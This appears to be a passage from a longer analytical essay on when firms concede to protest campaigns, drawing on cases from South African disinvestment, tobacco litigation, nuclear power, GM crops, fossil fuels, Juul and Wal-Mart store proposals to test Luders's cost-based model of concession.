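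Many American and British companies left South Africa in the 1980s. Under apartheid, a system of racial segregation, a white minority governed and the black majority could not vote. No foreign company could change that, just as Montgomery's bus company could not repeal the seating laws. Campaigners abroad increasingly asked companies to leave, so in one sense a firm that sold its South African subsidiary had conceded. But the campaigners wanted departures to hurt the white government, and a company did very little harm to that government if it sold its factory to the local managers and kept shipping them parts. Doerner's *South Africa Pullout Parade* quotes Richard Knight of the American Committee on Africa, a New York campaign group, as saying, "We want an end to all sales."

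### What it cost to stay

Campaigners in New York could do little to a factory in Port Elizabeth, so they put pressure on its parent company. One way was to propose shareholder resolutions calling for anything from a halt to new investment to complete withdrawal. Of the more than 350 American companies with direct investments in South Africa in the 1980s, 176 received at least one resolution, according to Bryn Mawr College, which took part in shareholder activism itself. A resolution doesn't reduce a company's sales, but it means executives have to answer in public.

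Universities, churches, states and pension funds could also sell their shares in these companies, which is called divestment. A company's own departure from South Africa is called disinvestment. By the autumn of 1986, at least 15 states and 116 colleges had sold such shares or announced plans to, Doerner reports. These sales cost the companies less than it might seem, because other investors bought the shares and the companies kept their customers. Some sellers worried more about their own losses. Swarthmore College planned to cut faculty salaries by 1 percent in case its investments earned less, according to Multinational Monitor's *Keeping the Profit in Apartheid* (1987).

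Purchasing rules threatened sales directly. Of the 70 American cities that had acted against companies or banks with South African ties, 32 also restricted their own purchases from such companies. British students boycotted Barclays Bank, whose share of the student market fell from 27 to 17 percent between 1983 and 1985, according to the Anti-Apartheid Movement's *The South African Disconnection* (1988). When Barclays sold its remaining 40 percent stake in a South African bank in November 1986, its chairman called the decision commercial but admitted that the protests had hurt business elsewhere, according to South African History Online.

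Foreign banks also cut their lending to South Africa, though campaigners had less to do with that. *U.S. Sanctions Against South Africa* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, attributes the decline to political instability, a weak economy and the country's 1985 freeze on debt repayments. As a result, manufacturers had poorer customers and more trouble paying for imported parts.

In October 1986 Congress enacted the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Reagan's veto, banning new American investments and loans but letting existing businesses stay. A profitable subsidiary could carry on much as before, but one that needed money from its parent was in trouble.

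Executives called the combined nuisance of protests, resolutions and inquiries the "hassle factor". One American executive complained that South Africa brought in 10 percent of the company's profits but took up 50 percent of the board's time. These round numbers are probably rough estimates, but management time is a real disruption cost that doesn't show up in sales figures.

### The Sullivan Principles

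Many American companies first tried adopting a code of conduct, which was cheaper than leaving. Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia, joined the board of General Motors (GM) in 1971 and immediately tried to get the company out of South Africa. He settled instead for the code, known as the Sullivan Principles, which GM and 11 other companies signed in 1977, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa*. Signatories promised to desegregate their workplaces, give equal pay for equal work, train and promote black employees, and improve workers' lives outside the factory. By October 1981, 144 of about 350 American companies in the country had signed, according to Schmidt's *One Step--in the Wrong Direction*.

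Companies that signed the Sullivan Principles paid an annual fee of $1,200 to $8,400, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Sullivan Principles* (1986), and a consulting firm rated their compliance every year. A hostile account, the Heritage Foundation's *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles*, puts the paperwork alone at over $100,000 for many companies. The companies had also given $200 million to community projects since 1977, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US pullouts hurt anti-apartheid groups*. Spread over roughly ten years and the 146 companies on the list at its peak, that is about $140,000 a year each, which a large multinational could easily afford.

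In return, the companies gained some protection. In November 1986 Yale agreed to sell its shares in companies that had not signed, but kept about $385 million invested in others that operated in South Africa.

Sullivan himself came to think the code was not enough. In 1985 he added a requirement that companies work to eliminate apartheid laws, and he gave South Africa two years to abolish the system. On 3 June 1987, three days after his deadline passed, he asked all the remaining American companies to leave within nine months and called for a trade embargo. He said many companies had made great progress toward equal opportunity, but the main pillars of apartheid remained and black South Africans still could not vote. A council of 104 chief executives regretted his decision and promised to keep following the principles without him.

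The code had never included the protesters' main demand, the vote. A company could desegregate its canteen and promote black managers without giving anyone the vote. The code's protection depended on investors and colleges accepting it as good enough, so companies were less protected once its author said it was not. In the earlier formula, p, the chance that this concession would end the protest, fell while the concession cost as much as ever. By 1993 only 50 signatory companies remained in South Africa, according to *Stampeding toward the Exit*, a book chapter on the withdrawals.

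### General Motors and IBM

GM's South African subsidiary had 3,056 workers and sales of $310 million in 1984, according to The Press' *G.M. abandons S.A. plant* (1986). GM's worldwide sales that year were about $84 billion, so South Africa contributed less than half of one percent. The subsidiary had been losing money since 1981 or 1982, and its market share had fallen from 12 to 5 percent.

In May 1986 GM made a small concession by stopping vehicle sales to the South African police and military. The Los Angeles Times' *GM Halts Sales to South Africa Police, Military* (1986) reports that the company wanted to comply fully with sanctions the Reagan administration had imposed the previous autumn. Five months later GM announced that it was leaving South Africa. Its chairman, Roger Smith, blamed the losses and the slow pace of reform.

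GM sold the business to its own local executives. Doerner reports that it planned to finance their purchase of $176 million in assets and lend them another $44 million to clear the subsidiary's debts. Daily Investor's *The strange deal where General Motors paid four South Africans* describes GM as in effect paying the buyers to take the factory. The Act did not force companies to leave, although Mark Barnes, a banker who worked in South Africa at the time, later said that sanctions had required GM to do so. The Act did stop GM from lending more to a subsidiary that could not support itself. Loans to the buyers might also have become illegal when the Act took effect on 16 November, so GM had reason to hurry.

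The factory, renamed Delta, kept assembling GM cars from imported parts, and GM still collected licence fees and sold it kits. Because production would continue, Gary Glaser, an analyst at First Boston, concluded that the motive was political. He thought GM wanted to avoid resistance from American consumers and investors, and that poor sales in South Africa only made the decision easier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM to Sell S. Africa Plants; Apartheid, Financial Woes Cited* (1986). Multinational Monitor points out that the sale also freed the business from the Sullivan Principles and from the American ban on supplying the police and military. GM's departure allowed the factory to undo the May concession.

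The computer maker IBM announced its departure the next day. Its case is more useful for judging the effect of protest, because its South African business still made a profit. The business was small. It had fewer than 1,500 employees, owned no buildings and brought in less than 1 percent of IBM's 1985 sales of $50 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM to End Its Presence in S. Africa*. Anti-apartheid groups had been asking IBM to leave for 15 years. IBM's chairman, John Akers, avoided mentioning them and cited the deteriorating political and economic situation. But he also said IBM was acting "before our freedom of action is further limited", which suggests that it feared future restrictions more than current conditions.

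IBM sold its South African subsidiary to a new company under the local manager, Jack Clarke, and lent it money. The company would keep selling and servicing IBM machines. Multinational Monitor reports that IBM was negotiating a renewable three-year contract to supply products and a five-year contract for spare parts. Of the four big companies whose departures the magazine describes (GM, IBM, Coca-Cola and Kodak), only Kodak cut off all trade.

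At least 57 of the 114 American companies that left South Africa between January 1986 and April 1988 kept a licence, loan, supply contract or similar tie there. Budlender's *Assessing the effects of disinvestment by US companies* takes this figure from a report by the Investor Responsibility Research Center, a Washington group that monitored shareholder issues. In the article that follows Budlender's, Mike Sarakinsky writes that only 13 of the 114 closed their operations completely, with the loss of just over 1,000 jobs.

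Even a sale that left trade intact could help the campaign. South Africa's finance minister, Barend du Plessis, warned in 1987 that a company with business in the country would fight sanctions at home, whereas one that had left "sits back with its arms folded". But companies that left often stopped donating. *Blacks Are The Losers As US Companies Pull Out* describes another IRRC study, which found that the departures had little effect on the economy but deprived community programs and anti-apartheid groups of much of their funding.

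### Protest or a bad economy?

The Anti-Apartheid Movement, a British campaign group, counted the companies that disposed of all their South African investments.

| | American companies | British companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 40 | 6 |
| 1986 | 50 | 14 |
| 1987 | 54 | 39 |
| January to March 1988 | 8 | 2 |

The dates alone do not distinguish the effect of protest from that of the economy. Pressure on American companies began to grow in about 1984, when a new period of unrest started in South Africa and frightened investors. The annual return on foreign capital there had also fallen, from 15 percent in 1967 to close to zero by 1984.

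Comparing companies from different countries is more informative, since they all faced the same South African economy. In 1984 there were 406 American and 364 British firms in the country. About one in ten of the American firms left in 1985, but fewer than one in fifty of the British. West German and Swiss companies had still not joined the trend by early 1988. A bad economy cannot explain these differences by itself. American companies faced city and state purchasing rules, and the campaign for withdrawal was strongest in America and Britain. But British companies had much more invested, about 40 percent of all foreign capital in the country, so leaving probably cost them more.

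The federal law seems to have affected the timing. The IRRC had counted 22 American departures in 1986 by 21 October, when IBM made its announcement. If the Anti-Apartheid Movement's total of 50 for the year defines departures the same way, more than half of them came in the last ten weeks, around the deadline for lending money to buyers.

*South African Disinvestment*, a 1988 economics article, compared American companies and found that those with more of their shares held by institutional investors, such as pension funds, were more likely to run fair employment programs and also more likely to leave South Africa. Shareholder pressure could explain this, because campaigners concentrated on these institutions. But institutions also tend to own large, famous companies, which attract protest from other groups too.

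In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) examined how share prices moved when legislators or shareholders announced pressure on companies with South African operations, and when companies announced that they were leaving. Neither kind of announcement had much discernible effect on the companies' value. They attribute this to how little the companies had at stake in South Africa.

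This weakens the claim that divestment drove companies out by depressing their share prices, but it is less of a problem for Luders's argument, which requires only that protest cost a company more than leaving did. If leaving cost almost nothing, lost boardroom time and a few lost city contracts could be enough to make a company leave.

Meznar, Nigh and Kwok (1994), in *Effect of Announcements of Withdrawal from South-Africa on Stockholder Wealth*, found a larger effect. Shares fell significantly when companies announced their withdrawal, especially if they left early. In *Announcements of withdrawal from South Africa revisited* (1998), they concluded that timing was critical to making sense of the conflicting results. An early leaver may have given up business before protest had made staying expensive. Investors may also have taken an early departure as a sign that the business was doing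 worse than they had thought.

### The price of leaving

A campaign can threaten a company's sales worldwide, while leaving the disputed market costs the company only what it earns there. Suppose a company makes $5 million a year in South Africa and a campaign costs it $8 million a year elsewhere. If it gives away its South African business but keeps $2 million a year in licence fees, it loses $3 million a year by leaving and saves $8 million, provided the campaign ends. A second company loses the same $8 million a year to the campaign but makes $50 million a year in South Africa, of which it could keep $20 million in fees. It would lose $30 million a year to save $8 million, so it stays.

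The oil company Mobil had the biggest American investment in South Africa, worth $400 million, and in June 1988 it warned that it would sue the US government for that amount if Congress forced it out. Companies with less at stake left more readily, which may be why American capital remained in the country despite the departures. GAO's *South Africa* (1988) reports that more than half of the American companies left after 1984, yet American direct investment rose by 4 percent because companies reinvested their earnings.

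Small stakes are a weaker explanation for the exit of Steiner, a family-owned laundry business based in Salt Lake City. About a third of its employees worldwide worked in South Africa, and it had no outside shareholders to answer to, yet it sold its subsidiary there in June 1988, citing mounting pressure and the threat of more. Students in its home city had built shanties on campus in protest. Its South African workers earned very little, so the subsidiary may have brought in much less than a third of its profits. Steiner also had a buyer, and a firm can sell a large business without losing much if it gets a fair price.

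With so many companies leaving, sellers struggled to get good prices. Barclays received £82 million for a business it had valued at £100 million. Exxon found no local buyer with enough money, so it set up a trust in Jersey and lent it the money to buy the business. Exchange controls also forced departing companies to take their money out at a special rate, about a quarter below the ordinary one in 1988. Companies could take out licence royalties at the ordinary rate, so those that kept a licence got some of their money out on better terms and kept their customers.

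IBM resisted for 15 years, then left South Africa after a review of about two weeks. Campaigners could reasonably count this as a victory, but IBM had less than 1 percent of its sales at stake and expected to keep some of those. If South Africa had supplied a third of IBM's profits, the same protests might have won only another code of conduct. The number of companies that left is therefore a poor guide to what a similar campaign could win from a firm with much more to lose, especially one that cannot leave because the disputed product is its main business.

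## Movements against an industry's main product

A core-product demand is a demand that a firm stop or sharply limit selling its main product. Campaigners who ask a cigarette company to stop selling cigarettes are making one, and people who want AI developers to stop building more capable models are asking for much the same. Most of the movements described so far wanted a firm to change how it made or sold its product, or whom it hired, and the firm could go on selling the product afterwards. Woolworth's could serve the same coffee after it desegregated, and Coca-Cola could sell the same drinks after it changed the gas in its coolers. IBM could leave South Africa because it sold nearly all its computers elsewhere, but a cigarette company could not give up cigarettes and keep most of its sales.

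Suppose a firm earns $10,000 a week in profit from its only product, and a boycott halves that. Refusing to concede costs the firm $5,000 a week while the boycott lasts, but conceding costs it $10,000 a week permanently. The firm therefore does better by refusing, even if the boycott never ends. Conceding is better only if the protest turns the product's profit into a lasting loss, and then the firm would have reason to drop the product anyway. The exception is a firm with other business that the protest can damage, as IBM had.

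The concession cost of a core-product demand can therefore come close to the value of the whole firm. *The New Abolitionism*, a 2014 essay in The Nation, estimated that keeping the planet roughly habitable would require companies and governments to give up fossil fuels worth about $20 trillion, or $10 trillion if that estimate was double the true figure. It identifies only one American precedent for a loss on this scale, the abolition of slavery, which took a civil war. The essay compares only the money at stake and rejects any moral comparison.

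Luders's argument predicts that a producer will resist such a demand under almost any protest, though it may offer something smaller.

### Cigarettes

American cigarette companies long refused to settle with smokers who sued them. They spent millions fighting each case and won, which discouraged other smokers from suing. This strategy stopped working after 1994. A paralegal had stolen some 4,000 pages from the cigarette maker Brown and Williamson, and the pages indicated that the companies had hidden what they knew about the health effects of smoking. A new Florida law let the state sue for the cost of treating sick smokers as a group, without proving what had harmed each one. *The Tobacco Deal* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1998) reports that R. J. Reynolds was defending 54 cases at the end of 1994 and 540 by March 1998.

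Share prices show how much the lawsuits threatened to cost. Bulow and Klemperer estimate that at the end of March 1997 investors valued RJR's American cigarette business at about $1 billion, after allowing for its food business and foreign cigarettes. That was less than the American cigarette business was likely to earn in the rest of the year.

Even so, RJR could not have escaped the lawsuits by giving up cigarettes, because people were suing over cigarettes it had already sold. In the earlier formula, p was close to zero for that concession. But a settlement could end many of the lawsuits, and in June 1997 the largest companies agreed to one with most of the state attorneys general. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, restrict their marketing and accept federal regulation in return for protection from much of the litigation.

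The companies would have paid far less than the headline figure. All but $10 billion of it was to come from what amounted to a tax on cigarettes, eventually reaching 62 cents a pack. Bulow and Klemperer calculate that this would cut sales by about 12 percent and cost the companies about $1 billion a year in profit, while raising $13 billion a year, mostly from smokers. They put the total cost of the deal at perhaps 40 percent of what the companies' American business would have been worth without any lawsuits. Investors had already written off most of that value, so the companies had good reason to sign.

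The deal was also a joint settlement. If every company paid the same tax, none could win customers by refusing to raise its prices. Only Liggett, which had less than 2 percent of the market and was close to bankruptcy, had settled on its own. In 1996 it settled with five states, admitted the dangers of smoking and handed over documents that would damage its rivals, but like them it went on selling cigarettes.

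The 1997 tobacco deal needed an act of Congress. Most public health groups had refused to join the talks, with slogans such as "there's no negotiating with killers", and they lobbied for a tougher bill. The companies then campaigned against the bill, and it failed in the Senate in June 1998. That November the companies signed a smaller agreement with the states. Bulow later argued that this agreement had preserved the companies' profits at smokers' expense, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007). Newswise's *Tobacco's Big Four Still Smokin' Despite Huge Penalty* reports research finding that the companies' revenue had risen since the settlement and their shares had done better than average.

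The lawsuits cannot explain most of the decline in smoking. American adults smoked an average of 4,345 cigarettes a year in 1963 and 2,423 in 1997, and about four-fifths of that drop had happened by 1990. The anti-smoking movement may still deserve some credit, since Mercy For Animals (2022) traces the movement's fight with the industry through research, legislation and the courts back to 1964. Smoking bans were easier to win than an end to cigarettes, because the legislators and employers who adopted them did not sell cigarettes.

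### Reactors that nobody finished

Utilities that ordered nuclear reactors sold electricity, which they could also generate from coal or gas. Giving up a planned reactor was therefore a core-product concession for the companies that built reactors, but not for the utilities.

According to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, opponents of the nuclear plants at Diablo Canyon in California and Seabrook in New Hampshire became experts on each plant's faults and on regulatory law. They could use this knowledge to contest a plant's license. Delay is expensive because a utility that has borrowed $1 billion at 10 percent owes $100 million in interest for every year the plant remains unfinished. Lanouette's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985* reports that New York's Shoreham plant took 12 years and $4.2 billion to complete, and Diablo Canyon took 17 years and $5.6 billion. Those totals do not show how much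 of the time or money was due to the plants' opponents.

The US nuclear industry was already in economic trouble when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40 percent of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, Koomey quotes a magazine's summary of the contrary "received wisdom" that the industry's long decline began immediately after the accident.

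Devanney goes further in *The anti-nukes scuppered nuclear*, a blog post named after the view he rejects. He argues that reactors had become too expensive by 1975, that utilities ordered only a handful after that year and none after 1978, and that the first protest against nuclear power as such took place in 1975, in Germany. If he is right, American utilities lost interest in reactors before there was much of a movement against nuclear power. He concedes that people had sporadically opposed individual plants before then, and one would expect the licensing delays to have come from those local fights. The delays may have added to the costs, but the timing suggests that they were not the main reason utilities stopped ordering reactors.

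It is harder to assign responsibility for the 60 percent of cancellations that came later. The accident led regulators to write more rules and enforce them more strictly, which raised costs again, and the older economic problems remained. The movement probably had the most effect where it gave a utility one more reason to abandon a plant that already looked like a bad investment.

Utilities were much less willing to close running reactors. Cancelling a half-built plant saves its owner the cost of finishing it, but closing a working one means losing the income from a plant that has already cost billions to build. Even at Three Mile Island, the undamaged reactor restarted in 1985 and ran until 2019. Physics Today lists cheap natural gas and slow growth in electricity demand among the reasons for the closures that forecasters expected after that.

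### Supermarkets and seed companies

Monsanto and other companies that developed genetically modified (GM) crops sold seed to farmers, so shoppers in Manchester or Lyon could hardly boycott Monsanto, but they could easily change supermarkets.

In 1998 Iceland Foods, a British supermarket chain, said it would stop using GM ingredients in its own-brand food. Almost every large supermarket chain and food manufacturer in Britain and continental Europe then did the same, according to *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us about the Adoption* (Mohorčich, 2018). A few big chains dominated European food retailing and competed hard over the perceived quality of their food, so none wanted to be the last to sell GM products. Conceding also cost supermarkets little, because food processors could already buy non-GM crops from other suppliers, and a supermarket that dropped GM soya could still sell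 products such as biscuits.

Hostility to GM food had grown quickly. In the summer of 1996 a tomato paste labeled as genetically altered outsold all its competitors in Britain. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 51 to 81 percent in Greece. Campaigners contributed to this, but so did an unrelated scare over mad cow disease in Britain. After the public learned of the danger in March 1996, many Europeans stopped trusting what governments told them about food safety.

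The structure of the industry mattered as well as the food scare. Schurman and Munro's *Targeting capital* compares the British movement, which effectively closed the country's market for GM food, with the American one, which it describes as having a negligible impact. Schurman's *Fighting "frankenfoods"* also treats industry structure as a primary reason for the movement's success in western Europe. American food retailing was less concentrated, so no small group of chains could dictate to suppliers in the same way. But "negligible" slightly understates the American movement's impact, since some buyers gave way there too. Restaurant chains and caterers told American farmers they were worried about campaigns over their french fries, and farmers stopped growing GM potatoes. Frito-Lay, Gerber and Heinz gave up GM ingredients in 1999.

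Governments then turned against genetically modified (GM) crops as well. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth gave sympathetic countries scientific objections to each new crop, and by 1998 those countries' requests for more data had halted the European Union's approval system. France and Britain, which had supported the technology, changed their positions as public opinion turned against it. Two decades later, Europe grew only one GM crop, a type of corn, in modest quantities in Spain.

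The seed companies kept making GM seed. Farmers around the world planted 1.7 million hectares of GM crops in 1996, 39.9 million in 1999, when European opposition was at its height, and 185.1 million in 2016. The movement did hurt the industry, however. According to the publisher's summary of Schurman and Munro's *Fighting for the Future of Food*, some of the largest firms cut their investment in agriculture, concentrated on a few crops or sold their farm divisions. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German drug companies, found that the movement against biotechnology made investment seem riskier and led some firms to favor projects outside Germany. Those firms withdrew from the place where they faced opposition but kept the technology, much as IBM and General Motors did in South Africa.

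### Coal, oil and the best counterexample

The climate movement borrowed divestment from the campaign against apartheid. Bill McKibben, who helped start the climate campaign, writes in ZNetwork's *Money is the oxygen on which the fire of global warming burns* that by 2019 funds worth more than $11 trillion had sold some or all of their fossil fuel shares. He adds that Peabody Energy, the largest American coal company, cited divestment as one of the pressures on it when it went bankrupt in 2016, and that Shell called it a "material adverse effect". But companies have reason to list every difficulty they can think of when they write to investors or creditors. Peabody also faced competition from cheap shale gas, as American production had quadrupled in the four years to 2014.

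Campaigners have also tried to stop particular projects. In Climate Now's *Episode 84*, McKibben credits the defeat of the Keystone XL oil pipeline to Indigenous leaders and Nebraska farmers, joined by people who lived far from the route. The company abandoned the pipeline only after President Biden revoked its permit in 2021.

The Danish power company DONG Energy seems to have done what Luders argues producers will not do. In 2006 fossil fuels made up 85 percent of its portfolio, and it produced about a third of Denmark's emissions, according to the Danish Energy Agency. In November 2009 German environmentalists carried an inflatable dinosaur through Copenhagen to protest against a coal plant that DONG planned to build at Lubmin on the Baltic coast. DONG dropped the plant the next month. It sold the last of its oil and gas production in 2017, renamed itself Ørsted, and closed its last coal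 plant in 2024. Corporate Knights' *How Orsted ditched coal and became a titan of offshore wind* calls this one of the most radical corporate transformations of all time.

DONG, however, is not a very convincing example of a producer giving up a profitable main product under protest. It mainly supplied power, and its customers could use electricity from wind turbines just as well as from coal. It also produced oil and gas, but it sold that business instead of shutting it down.

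Financial pressure also pushed DONG away from coal, as its credit outlook was getting worse. In June 2009, Innovest's *Dong Energy* (2009) estimated that offshore wind would cost about €65 million a year less than the Lubmin plant at expected carbon prices. The environmental group WWF, which wanted the plant stopped, had commissioned the report, so it may overstate the savings. But Industrial Info Resources' *Dong Energy Cancels Two Coal-Fired Projects* (2009) reports that when DONG dropped another coal plant, in Scotland, that October, it blamed the recession and falling energy prices.

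Protest probably did help to stop Lubmin, through its effect on politicians. Global Energy Monitor's *Lubmin Power Station* cites a report from April 2008 that Social Democrats in the state government had threatened to resign if construction went ahead. According to Webster's *Denmark’s DONG Energy abandons another coal power plant* (2009), local groups said the board gave up because it doubted that the government would support the plant. DONG was also unusual because the Danish state had owned 73 percent of it in 2006 and was hosting a United Nations climate conference in the month DONG dropped the plant. A government can care about embarrassment when ordinary shareholders may not.

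The e-cigarette maker Juul came closer to giving up its main product when it stopped selling mint pods in the United States in November 2019, during a national backlash against teenage vaping (Los Angeles Times, *Juul stops selling mint-flavored vape pods in U.S., keeps menthol*, 2019). Mint made up 70 percent of Juul's pod sales, according to CSP Daily News' *Juul Pulls Mint Pods*.

However, Juul would have lost much less than 70 percent of its sales, because it kept menthol and its customers had already shown they would switch flavors. After it stopped selling fruit and dessert flavors in shops in 2018, the share of high school vapers who used mint or menthol rose from 38.1 to 57.3 percent. Juul also kept selling mint in other countries (*Juul Labs to stop sales of mint-flavored nicotine pods in US*, 2019).

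Juul may not have been able to sell mint pods for much longer. The Food and Drug Administration was preparing to ban most flavors, and Walmart and Walgreens had said they would stop selling e-cigarettes, according to KFF Health News' *Juul To Voluntarily Stop Selling Mint-Flavored Pods Ahead Of Anticipated Ban*. If a ban was coming, Juul gave up only the sales it would have made before the ban took effect. Myers (2019), speaking for an anti-smoking group in *Juul’s Decision to End Sales of Mint Pods Is Not a Substitute*, said the company was seeking good publicity for something regulators would soon require.

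### Winning through customers, banks and regulators

Campaigners did not persuade the main producers in any of these industries to give up a profitable core product. They had more success when they made business more expensive for the producers, as lawsuits did for cigarette makers, or put pressure on someone the producers depended on. These four famous industries are a small and unrepresentative sample, but Kevin Young's book on the climate movement reaches a similar conclusion. According to UMass Amherst's *Kevin A. Young Authors New Book, 'Abolishing Fossil Fuels'*, he found that activists did best against the industry's banks, insurers, investors and customers, and against the regulators and judges who decide on pipelines and power plants.

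Banks, for example, can do without their fossil fuel business. In an article excerpted in Post Carbon Institute's *McKibben on the money fuelling climate change in The New Yorker* (2019), McKibben pointed out that fossil fuels accounted for only about 7 percent of JPMorgan Chase's lending and underwriting, though Chase had reportedly provided the industry with $196 billion in three years. If both met a demand to stop supporting fossil fuels, Chase would lose a small part of its business and an oil company would lose nearly all of it. In Luders's terms, the bank could be an accommodator, while the oil company is a resister.

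A bank's refusal to lend only hurts a producer if other lenders don't take the bank's place. In *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, Green and Vallee (2024) studied banks that had adopted policies against financing coal. Coal companies that relied on those banks got less financing and seem to have found few substitutes, and their power plants were more likely to retire. A draft from January 2024 estimated that the policies had prevented about a gigaton of greenhouse gas emissions. The published version lowered this estimate to 0.62 gigatons, more than many countries emit in a year.

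Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) found a much smaller effect when they studied bank policies against mountaintop removal, a method of mining coal by blasting away the tops of mountains. On average, the policies made no meaningful difference to bank lending or the amount of mining. Banks that were large, under media pressure or operating in the affected states were more likely to cut these loans. That fits Luders's argument, since those banks had more to lose from bad publicity. The findings also suggest that some other banks made a token concession, announcing a policy but lending as before. The two studies cover different policies, so they may both be right, but a bank's promise will not necessarily reduce its lending.

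Conceding can also be expensive for a third party. Convenience stores sold 47 percent of America's cigarettes in the late 1990s, and Bulow and Klemperer say their owners opposed higher cigarette taxes and limits on where shops could sell cigarettes. A movement needs a third party that can do without the producer but is hard for the producer to replace. European supermarkets met only the first condition. They could fill their shelves without GM ingredients, but Monsanto could still sell seed to farmers in the United States, Brazil and Argentina, where most of the world's GM crops grow.

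## Do firms really weigh these costs?

As Turner and De Fazio summarize him, Luders claims that targets act on a rational assessment of the costs, not out of ideology or emotion. This is a stronger claim than saying that firms behave as if they compared costs. A cigarette company that refuses to stop selling cigarettes is doing what Luders predicts, but it might also refuse if its executives had never compared costs and simply disliked taking orders from campaigners.

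### Inferring the costs from the decision

Suppose a store holds out through a long boycott. A historian concludes that conceding must have looked costly to the owner, then uses that cost to explain why the owner held out. If the store had given in, the historian would have concluded that conceding looked like it would cost little. Used this way, the argument can't predict what a firm will do, because it fits any outcome.

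Evidence from before the decision avoids this problem, but each kind has limits. Sales figures, like those the Birmingham students obtained, show how much a store could lose from a protest, but not how much its owner expected to lose by conceding. Minutes and letters can reveal those expectations, though people at a meeting may exaggerate a danger to persuade the others.

Market structure is a cruder guide, but researchers can measure it for hundreds of targets at once. Biggs and Andrews used census figures for Black residents' incomes in 1959, the year before the sit-ins, so merchants' later decisions could not have affected the figures. Those incomes helped predict desegregation, but the two measures of local businesses' exposure mostly did not, which could not have happened if the argument were circular. Where each firm responds on its own, as in strikes and some boycotts, Biggs and Andrews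 recommend measuring individual firms instead of whole cities.

### A minister who did not waver

Turner and De Fazio tested the argument on Northern Ireland's government in 1968. Scholars often compare Northern Ireland with the American South, and they reasoned that a theory should first be shown to work in a similar case. A civil rights movement wanted fair access to public housing for the Catholic minority and a vote for every adult in local elections. Only ratepayers, who paid a local property tax, could vote in those elections, and companies had votes too. On 5 October police beat marchers in Derry in front of Irish television cameras, and people around the world saw the pictures.

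The researchers worked out the government's costs from cabinet minutes and police letters. Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, threatened to end all financial agreements with Northern Ireland, and later to impose a wider right to vote himself. Ministers therefore stood to lose money and power if the protests continued. But if they widened the right to vote, they expected violence from loyalists (Protestants committed to the union with Britain), a backlash from their own voters and a larger Catholic electorate that opposed them.

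With both costs high, we would expect the government to be a vacillator, and it behaved like one. It banned marches in Derry, then announced a package of reforms that left out the wider vote. The package relieved some of the pressure by leading moderate civil rights groups to call a truce, but a student group still planned another march.

The cabinet's behavior only weakly supports Luders, since the prediction allows a vacillator to do almost anything. Steady resistance is one of the few things it rules out, yet William Craig, the minister of home affairs, resisted steadily. Craig told Wilson that local councils should lose their important powers, which would have left elected councillors in charge of street lighting and refuse collection. Nine days later he banned the marches, although police officers in Derry had wanted to let the next one go ahead. When the police told the cabinet that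 they could not enforce the ban, most ministers accepted their advice, but Craig still worried about what loyalists would do if the government lifted it. He lost his post because of his outspoken resistance, and he opposed the movement for the rest of his life.

Turner and De Fazio conclude that the model failed to predict Craig's behavior. They propose adding emotional and ideological costs to the comparison. A minister who felt as strongly about the British Crown as Craig did would find some concessions painful even if they saved his job.

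Turner and De Fazio also consider whether Craig had been weighing his own prospects all along. After his dismissal he led a loyalist association, and when Britain imposed direct rule in 1972 he was well placed to compete for power. They answer that the model would still predict that he wavered while he was a minister. But that assumes his costs were the same as the cabinet's. A cut in British money would have hurt the whole government, while losing loyalist support might have hurt Craig more than most of his colleagues. If so, he was a resister by Luders's definition. Cabinet minutes are unlikely to settle this, because ministers seldom announce such ambitions in cabinet. The minutes also record Craig telling Wilson that the Irish Republican Army was behind the civil rights movement, which may reflect what he wanted Wilson to believe as much as what he feared.

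Adding emotional costs improves the argument only if researchers can measure them before the decision. Otherwise they can attribute any surprising refusal to strong feelings and any surprising concession to weak ones. They could use old speeches, memberships and votes as a measure. They might predict, for example, that of two ministers with similar constituencies, the one with the longer record of hard-line speeches would hold out longer. If such records made no difference, the amended argument would be wrong. The argument also has to assume that some loss would be large enough to make the target give in. Someone who would refuse whatever the loss is following a principle, and researchers cannot use costs to predict when that person will concede.

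We can't tell from one politician how common such people are in business. Biggs and Andrews cite Wright's view that Southern store owners resisted out of fear of rivals that were still segregated, not out of ideological commitment. Conviction probably matters most in firms whose owner also runs them, because shareholders can replace a hired manager who loses too much money for a cause.

### How Wal-Mart used protest to learn its costs

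Firms often do not know what disruption or concession would cost them, and many Southern merchants badly misjudged what they would lose by desegregating. If firms' estimates are mostly guesswork, comparing the two costs may not explain much about their decisions. But a firm can sometimes find out what a protest would cost before it commits itself.

In *Trouble in Store*, Ingram, Yue and Rao (2010) studied 1,599 proposals that Wal-Mart made for new stores in the United States between 1998 and 2005. Local people protested against 563 of them, for example with petitions, lawsuits or calls for limits on store size. By the end of 2007, Wal-Mart had opened about 35 percent of the stores that met protest and roughly 80 percent of the others. After adjusting for differences between places, Ingram and colleagues estimated that a protest reduced a store's chance of opening by 64 percent.

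So many protests would be odd if both sides knew the costs in advance. In Baron and Diermeier's model, a company that is going to lose gives in before the protest starts, and activists who are going to lose do not protest. But protests were hard to predict. Using facts such as a town's politics, education and earlier protests nearby, the researchers identified only 192 of the 563 protests and predicted 101 that did not happen. Wal-Mart presumably knew things about these towns that the researchers did not, but they found no sign that it was steering its proposals away from places likely to protest.

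They argue that Wal-Mart used the proposals as a test. By their generous estimate a proposal cost about $150,000, mostly for studies of traffic, noise and the like, while a store could cost more than $10 million. Suppose a store would earn $2 million over its life in a town that accepts it and lose $3 million in one that protests, and that 35 percent of towns protest. If the company builds without asking, it can expect

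0.65 × $2 million − 0.35 × $3 million = $250,000

per store. If it proposes first and withdraws whenever people protest, it can expect

0.65 × $2 million − $150,000 = $1.15 million

per proposal. It therefore makes sense for the company to provoke a good many protests. In Fort Worth, Texas, where Wal-Mart dropped a proposal in 2000, its representative thanked the people who had signed a petition against it for their "good solid information".

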